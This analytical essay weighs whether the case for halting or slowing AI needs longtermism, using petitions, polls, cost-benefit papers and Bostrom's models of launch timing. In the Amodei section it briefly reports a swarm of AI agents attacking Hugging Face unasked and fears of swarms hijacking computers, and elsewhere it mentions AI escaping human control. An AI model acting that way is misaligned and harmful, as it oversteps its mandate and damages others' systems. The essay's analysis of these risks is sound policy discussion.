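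If thezvi and Soares are right, we can infer little about what the signatories fear from a letter like this not mentioning extinction. Their individual comments, which thezvi collects, are more informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and writes that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", which may be a short version of the present-lives argument. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks that governments may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and should prepare for both. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether anyone will ever need to slow AI down, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan.

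The comment that dwells most on a cosmic future comes from an opponent of a halt, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy. The employee looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences, promises to fight to ensure humanity doesn't "pause forever", and sides with those who want to eliminate death and disease. The prospect of a vast future is part of what makes this person reluctant to stop. Concern for the long term doesn't reliably lead people to support a ban, though its critics and some of its supporters assume it does.

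The signatories may not be typical of their colleagues. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi also reproduces, compared the list with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed. The share was nearly 10% at Anthropic and about 2% at Google. The staff numbers probably include many people who don't work on frontier models, but we still can't tell from the letter what most employees think.

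### Amodei's reasons for slowing down, and for not stopping

Amodei was among those who signed. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

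Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of more capable AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse could follow as AI improves. He also lists bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks.

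Damage on that scale could justify slowing down for the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. It would not come close to justifying the measures in Yudkowsky's essay, because a war to prevent the damage might do more harm than the damage would. Anyone who quotes Amodei's warning in support of an indefinite worldwide halt is using it to argue for a different policy from the one he was supporting.

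Amodei also sees a downside to halting AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. These reasons against a halt concern people alive today. He thinks the idea of a pause in 2023 made little sense anyway, since researchers could have learned so little from the models of the day.

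The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports a further condition from the same essay, that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. Amodei (2026) repeated the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel that proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. He disputes that a halt would work and that developers cannot reduce the danger, but he does not dispute the moral premise of the present-lives argument here.

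### Later campaigns in 2026

In July the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit known for its alarming forecasts, asked for more than Amodei did. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can postpone it until the world is ready. A fourteen-year delay is milder than the indefinite halt that MIRI wants. It is also easier to defend to someone who cares only about people now alive, because most of them would still be alive when it ended.

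That autumn, a group of YouTube creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers launched a petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* also endorses the demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. It calls for governments to track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and to set up an international watchdog.

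Their list of grievances is the longest of any campaign here. It runs from fake content online and artists who have to compete with copies of themselves, through scams, undermined elections and children "shaped by algorithms no parent chose", to surveillance, AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and extinction. Of the three creators who explain why they signed, one cites the attack on Hugging Face, one wants to fight misinformation, and one wants to protect the environment and is worried about critical thinking and creativity. None of the three mentions dying, although the campaign warns that AI might be the last thing that ever happens to humanity.

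In the same season, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a report from the progressive news site Common Dreams. The act would prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. The prohibition has no stated end, but the act would bind only the United States. Sanders defends it by citing scientists who fear that AI could escape human control, among them Hinton, who puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Sanders also wants to curb the greed of technology companies.

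Common Dreams also reports a March Against AI Extinction in London that November. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, responded to it by supporting "a temporary, global pause". He named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, bioterrorism and loss of control to rogue AI, and he thinks the world is unprepared for any of them now. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China, because he thinks society needs time to adapt to the technology it already has and decide democratically what to do next. At least initially, he was asking for nearly as much as MIRI, but his argument did not depend on AI killing anyone.

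The clearest appeals to the risk to people alive today tend to come from individuals. Trazzi, for example, told the demonstrators outside OpenAI that AI might kill them and him. A speaker at a protest can address the audience directly, but an organisation that wants tens of thousands of signatures usually refers to "humanity", which includes both people alive now and those who might live later.

### The stated reasons side by side

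| Text | What it asks for | Drastic? | Reasons given | Deciding phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | No | Loss of control, jobs, propaganda | "replace us" |
| Center for AI Safety, statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | No. It doesn't ask for a halt. | Extinction | "risk of extinction from AI" |
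| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree | Partly. The ban is indefinite, but the text doesn't mention enforcement. | None in the statement. The announcement adds jobs, liberty, loss of control, national security and extinction. | "not lifted before" |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for a possible future slowdown | No | Loss of control | "the option to buy time" |
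| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower progress, checked by outside evaluators | No | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | "does not mean halting" |
| Team Human, autumn 2026 | A global slowdown, and no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree | Partly. The slowdown is mild, the ban is indefinite. | Children, jobs, elections, surveillance, loss of control, extinction | "It could also be the last" |
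| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | A US ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Partly. The ban is indefinite but national. | In Sanders's remarks: loss of control, extinction, corporate greed | "independent of human control" |

The first four texts are short, and none of them mentions future generations or astronomical value. The nearest is a line in the pause letter about humanity enjoying "a flourishing future with AI", which the signatories use to show that they aren't against the technology. Someone who rejects longtermism can therefore accept every reason in these four texts. This supports the logical claim that people can argue for such measures without a longtermist premise. It doesn't settle the psychological question of what motivates the signatories, because a longtermist could sign all four for reasons that don't appear in them.

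The table is weaker evidence that the present-lives argument has won wide support for drastic measures. The only statement that gives extinction as its sole reason doesn't ask for a halt. The three texts that ask for an indefinite ban come with lists of other harms or give no reasons in the text. A signatory mainly worried about jobs might withdraw their support on learning that the ban could lead to airstrikes, but MIRI's supporters probably wouldn't.

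### What polls add

Polls have a similar limitation. The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll with its statement on superintelligence. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who don't endorse the status quo may be undecided, or may want both modest rules and a race. The 64% is the relevant figure, but it measures support for a condition on superintelligence, not for enforcing that condition in other countries.

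Team Human cites a later poll, from September 2026, in which a slightly higher share, 68%, backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The organisers don't say how the pollsters worded the question, which matters because a respondent may like one half of the proposal much more than the other.

These percentages don't separate supporters by their reasons. Asking people whether they fear "human extinction" wouldn't either, because extinction means the loss of both present and future lives. Pollsters would have to vary one loss while keeping the other fixed. They could describe Parfit's case, in which everyone now alive enjoys a very long life and no more children are born, and ask how much people would give up to prevent it. They could then ask the same people how much they would give up to prevent a machine from killing everyone next year. Respondents who would give up a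 great deal to prevent the killing but nothing to prevent Parfit's case would be supporting a halt for the sake of people now alive.

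## What does ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify if only present people count?

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths when they write rules on road safety and pollution. Two papers apply this method to global catastrophes and to AI, though neither evaluates a halt. Both conclude that governments should spend far more on safety than they do now, even if future generations count for nothing. The first calculation is fairly sound, though it depends on a guess about how much the money would reduce the risk. The second seems to contain an error that makes its recommended spending too high.

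### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and removing the risk would save one of them on average. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life at $7 million. This figure measures what many people together would pay for small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $7 million.

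Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by looking at their choices. These include how much people spend on products such as smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later, usually by 2% to 7% for each year of delay.

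The method becomes unreliable for large risks. Someone who pays $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $700,000 to avoid a 1-in-10 chance, and most people don't have $700,000.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply cost-benefit analysis to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They base this on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, including a 10% existential risk from AI over a century.

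They propose that the US government fund a set of precautions for ten years, among them prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if the decade could play out in a thousand different ways, the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The benefit follows in four steps:

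1. At least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.1 × 5/9, or 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit still exceeds the cost, although Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest official value of life and the highest discount rate, and assumed that the government pays everything at the start. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. That share is worth about $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if everyone not yet born is ignored. With their best guess of a 0.5-point cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3%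 discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar, and support it with the thought experiment about possible decades rather than with measurements. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only Americans now alive count, which doesn't leave much room for error. On their less cautious assumptions, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

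The case for the AI spending looks stronger than the case for the whole package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of an itemised total of about $320 billion, most of which would go on biological threats. At the same rates, the benefit to Americans now alive would justify spending $10 billion if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or about one chance in 50,000. Only someone very sceptical about the danger, or about safety research, would think that $10 billion couldn't achieve that.

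Other countries' citizens would benefit as well, which matters for an international treaty on AI. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth the money for a group of countries that shared the bill.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* with a comparison to Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. Another weakness is that people knew staying at home would protect them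 from the virus, while nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI.

In a quick calculation, he also values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. That is more than the $85,000 of annual US GDP per person. He reckons that if the danger is ten to twenty years away, people might reasonably pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it.

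His model refines this by allowing for spending that only partly works. A typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger never returns. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consuming, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, and βV is the discounted value of the rest of the person's life. Spending should rise until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones assumes that the risk falls quickly at first and then levels off:

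δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and α sets how fast the money works. Jones chose a central value for each input, then drew 10 million random combinations from a range of values.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
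| Part of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | 180 years of average consumption, or about $10 million | Half to one and a half times as much |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

With the central values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future population the size of today's. Across the random combinations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year and is at least 1% in 65% of them.

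But in 33% of the combinations, the best amount to spend is zero, because the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. An initial risk of 0.1% is enough to produce this result. So is a 1% risk if spending can remove only a tenth of it, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the central case.

Jones's percentages are probably too high. In his central case, spending a full year's GDP lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000. Yet he recommends spending more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. In the March 2025 version of the paper, he seems to have mixed his units, valuing a life in years of consumption but counting a ten-year sacrifice as though it lasted one year. If the cost is counted for all ten years, the first dollar spent in the central case buys only about 42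 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

A 1% risk may still justify some spending. In his central case, Jones is very pessimistic about how much spending reduces risk. He assumes that $400 billion spent in the United States would lower a 1% risk by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to lower risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The two programmes aren't identical, but a twentyfold gap is large enough to determine whether the spending is justified, and neither paper has data that could resolve the difference.

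### Current estimates of the risk

Both calculations need a probability, preferably one for extinction within a stated time. Most published estimates are for something else.

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts, which collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median researcher gave a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from the 2023 round, in which researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes futures in which people survive under the control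 of machines, and the question has no deadline.

The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580. They think they heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes percentiles showing that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

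AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question about risk produced similar medians in 2023. Wording has a much larger effect on estimates of timing. The latest respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, but the difference in dates matters a great deal to a calculation that counts only present people, because most of today's adults will be dead by 2098.

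A newer survey has clear deadlines. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
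|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress**: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress**: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extinction would be one kind of catastrophe on this scale, so the same experts should give it a lower probability than the table shows. This implies that the median expert puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at no more than 1%, even with rapid progress.

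Some individual scientists are much more worried. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate that chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance above 10% over the same period.

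Another 10% estimate refers to something much milder. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an MIT AI Risk Initiative survey of more than 270 experts, who put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI in the next five years at 10% unless developers add safeguards. Catastrophic harm includes over a million deaths, but also $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it were expensive enough.

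The researchers' 10% also needs converting to a risk for a single decade. Spread evenly over a century, as Shulman and Thornley do with Ord's figure, it comes to about 1% per decade. But if the danger arrives with machines that outperform people at everything, most of the risk may fall within a few years of their arrival. Informed people's estimates for the next ten years therefore range from perhaps 0.1% to 10%.

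### The result at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

The table below applies both methods to that range. The second column adapts Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation to extinction, which kills everyone rather than five people in nine. It assumes, for illustration, that a programme removes a tenth of the risk. The last two columns give the best share of GDP to spend each year in Jones's central case, first from his published equation and then with the cost counted for all ten years.

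| Extinction risk over the decade | Value to Americans now alive of removing a tenth of it | Jones, as published | Jones, with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $94 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | $940 billion | 15.8% | 0% |
| 10% | $9.4 trillion | 39.5% | 15.8% |

A $400 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would fail a cost-benefit test if the risk were 0.1%, pass comfortably if it were 1%, and return more than 20 times its cost if it were 10%. Cheaper work could still be worthwhile at 0.1%. If $10 billion of research removed even a fiftieth of the risk, the benefit would be nearly twice the cost.

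At a 10% risk, both methods justify spending on a scale that rich countries normally reach only in a major war. Jones's model is the better guide at that level because it accounts for people's limited incomes, whereas multiplying $10 million by 10% gives $1 million a person, which few people could pay.

Shulman and Thornley put current spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. Anyone who thinks AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone this decade, and that safety research has a reasonable chance of helping, should want governments to spend many times more, even if they count only people alive today.

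### Why the longtermist argument "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they don't think democratic governments can base their policy on it. Many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They also think the longtermist argument "overshoots". It is meant to show that governments should do more about catastrophes, but it implies that even a minuscule cut in the probability of extinction is worth an extreme sacrifice by people now alive.

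Under such a policy, Shulman and Thornley write, governments might build self-sustaining colonies deep underground, with residents trained to rebuild civilisation and permanently cut off from everyone else. To fund this, they would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. They could pay scientists well to work on something other than technologies that add even slightly to the danger. Very cautious regulation might deprive people now alive of cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley expect a government that tried all this to lose the support of most of its citizens.

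Cost-benefit analysis can justify only limited spending on preventing extinction, because it is based on what people will pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. The best ways to prevent extinction also save present lives cheaply, so a government guided by ordinary analysis would fund them anyway, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk, and two precautions would each halve it. The first precaution adopted removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

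That argument works less well for AI if MIRI is right that only an enforced halt would reduce the danger much, because cheap measures would then remove very little of the risk. But the case for a halt still wouldn't need longtermism, since a halt might pass an ordinary cost-benefit test despite its expense if the risk is high enough.

Shulman and Thornley's example concerns technologies with very small risks, so they aren't claiming that only a longtermist could want to slow AI down. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths among people now alive would be about 8,200, and only a longtermist would stop a major technology for that reason. At 10%, the expected deaths are 820 million, and they don't calculate whether a halt would be worth its cost.

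### From spending to a halt

Jones doesn't calculate that either. He assumes companies will develop AI and asks how much to invest in making it safer. In both papers people give up money but still get the technology, which they would also give up under a halt.

Shulman and Thornley's method suggests how much a halt could cost before it stopped being worthwhile. If a halt halved a 10% risk of extinction over the decade, then on their cautious assumptions it would be worth about $47 trillion to Americans now alive, or roughly 17% of US GDP every year for ten years. Halving a 1% risk would be worth about 1.7% of GDP a year, and halving a 0.1% risk about 0.17%. The costs would include slower economic growth, enforcement and delayed medical advances. The medical delays could be the largest cost, since Jones notes from his earlier work that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers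 mortality.

A slowdown would cost less than a halt, so it could be justified at a lower risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might sensibly favour slowing but oppose stopping. Surveys don't always separate the two positions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development.

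Enforcing a halt could also kill people directly if it led to war. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that kills 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects a smaller famine, but both still put the expected deaths from such a war in the billions. If the war would kill 5.5 billion, each percentage point that a halt added to its probability would add 55 million expected deaths among people now alive. A halt that raised the probability of war by one point would still be well worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by five points, because that would prevent 410 million expected deaths. If it cut the risk by only half a point, it would prevent 41 million, fewer than the added risk of war would cause.

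## Could concern for people now alive favour building superintelligence sooner?

If superintelligence could cure diseases and ageing, many people now alive would die because of a halt. Bostrom calculates how large a risk of extinction existing people should accept for the chance of such a benefit, and how long they should wait while researchers try to reduce that risk. He finds that they should often accept a large risk and seldom wait for decades. The first result holds only if success would lengthen lives a great deal. The second depends partly on a simplification that makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are.

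### Launching now or never

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will die within decades.

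In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. His average of 40 years left without superintelligence is roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. His 1,400 years after a successful launch come from a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, since 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. Launching then raises average life expectancy if the catastrophe probability *x* satisfies

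(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows life to become better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Bostrom also calculates the limit for a success that adds only 20 years of life.

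| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure is the probability of catastrophe at which launching immediately and never launching would give existing people the same average number of years of life. Bostrom does not recommend taking that risk. The 33% figure is probably more useful to anyone arguing about a halt, because it doesn't depend on ending ageing. At a catastrophe probability of 10%, someone who counts only present people should prefer launching to never launching if success would add more than about four and a half years to the average life.

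But MIRI doesn't intend its halt to last forever, so the length of the wait matters more than the choice between now and never.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining catastrophe probability each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. If the launch comes after *t* years, people now alive can expect to live for an average of

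E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time they live through while waiting. The second is the time they gain afterwards, multiplied by their chance of surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself. p₀ is the catastrophe probability today, and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

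and if this comes out at zero or below, people should launch immediately.

The optimal wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow. If research is fast, the risk soon falls and further delay adds little safety. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. But if the risk is 99% and research makes no progress at all, the best course is never to launch.

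Bostrom then changes three assumptions. First, he lets people care less about more distant years. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life three decades from now counts for about 40% as much as this year, so the centuries that superintelligence might add lose most of their value. For the choice between now and never, this rate lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 15%, which is within Hinton's 10–20% estimate of the risk.

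Second, he makes life after a successful launch twice as good, which shortens the best delays again. Third, he adds some aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin flip between dying now and doubling the time they have left, although in the simple model accepting is as good as declining. The table shows the best delay under each set of assumptions.

| Starting risk | Share of the risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount | Discount, life twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
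|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

(For the first delay in the last row, Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years, apparently a misprint. His formula gives about 31.)

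The last two rows use assumptions close to MIRI's view that catastrophe is likely and safety research is slow. On those assumptions, concern for people now alive can by itself justify a halt lasting decades. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, it doesn't justify any delay unless research makes AI safer unusually fast.

Even the careful version of the model involves alarming gambles. If people are risk-averse and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, those who start with a 50% or greater chance that everyone dies should launch when that chance has fallen to about 21%.

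Bostrom also assumes only mild risk aversion. He takes his value, 0.26, from research in health economics. On the simplest reading, a person with this value would still accept a coin flip between immediate death and living about two and a half times as long as they otherwise would. Some people might accept that gamble, but most probably would not.

### What one year's delay costs

There is a simpler way to judge a short delay. Suppose a successful launch would give people so many extra years that the timing hardly matters to those who live to see it. If the catastrophe probability is *p*, launching now gives each person a 1 − p chance of a very long life. If everyone waits a year, they first have to survive the year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. Waiting therefore pays if

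0.9925 × (1 − p′) > 1 − p

where p′ is the catastrophe probability a year later. At a starting risk of 20%, p′ has to be below 19.4%, so the year has to cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In general, the cut must exceed about 0.75% × (1 − p).

| Catastrophe probability now | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
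| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.6 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

A year of research that removed a tenth of a 20% risk would cut it by two percentage points, more than three times what is needed. Yet in Bostrom's basic model the best delay in this case is only eight months, because he turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, the same for a child as for a ninety-year-old. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the actual number. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so fewer people would die in the early years of a delay than he assumes.

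Putting the actual death rate of 0.75% a year into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is probably an overestimate, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even at 1.5% a year, the formula gives a delay of about five years. The limits of 97% and 33% don't change, because they depend only on average life expectancy.

By the same reasoning, a longer delay can't save lives on balance among people now alive if the share of them who die during it is larger than the risk it could remove. The AI Futures Project's proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040 would mean a delay of about 14 years, in which some 870 million people, or 10.6% of those now alive, would die of other causes if deaths continued at today's rate. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a delay that made superintelligence perfectly safe would save,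 on average, about as many present people as died during it. If the probability is 20%, the delay would have to roughly halve the risk to do the same.

About 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, and probably more as the population ages. On these assumptions, the halt can't benefit present people on average if the risk of extinction is 10% or 20%, however well researchers use the time. If the risk starts at 50%, they would have to lower it below about 35% for the halt to benefit present people, and if it starts at 90%, lowering it to 87% would be enough.

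These figures assume that success practically ends ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, those who died waiting for it would miss out on much less. In Bostrom's model, the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay when the risk is 20% would then be about a sixth as large.

### The old, the ill and the poor

A halt could be good for some people now alive and bad for others, which an average doesn't show. A healthy twenty-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying this year should be willing to wait a year if that cut a 20% risk by as little as 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year would need a cut of about four points.

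Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time left. If governments give extra weight to whoever is worst off, a principle philosophers call prioritarianism, superintelligence should come sooner than his tables suggest. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

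The "full cup" view favours waiting longer. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy adds little, as with a cup that can't hold any more. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth very little, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch because they haven't had their seventy years yet. Bostrom gives no figures for this case, though he says the best delays would become significantly longer. As a rough guide, under his general formula the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would be 50% if superintelligence made life twice as good but the extra years counted for nothing, and close to zero without the improvement in quality.

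Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and pain that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that very old people value the time they have left, even in poor health, but not that they would risk their families' lives for another thousand years.

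### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time until developers can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between that point and full deployment. AGI usually means AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks, though Bostrom doesn't distinguish it sharply from superintelligence. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then study the actual system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

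In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for the next year and 5% for the following five years, and stays at 2% after that. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, and today's risk is 20% or 50%, they would do best to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

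He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before they deploy it. He adds that if they can test the system, they should launch only once the tests go well, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

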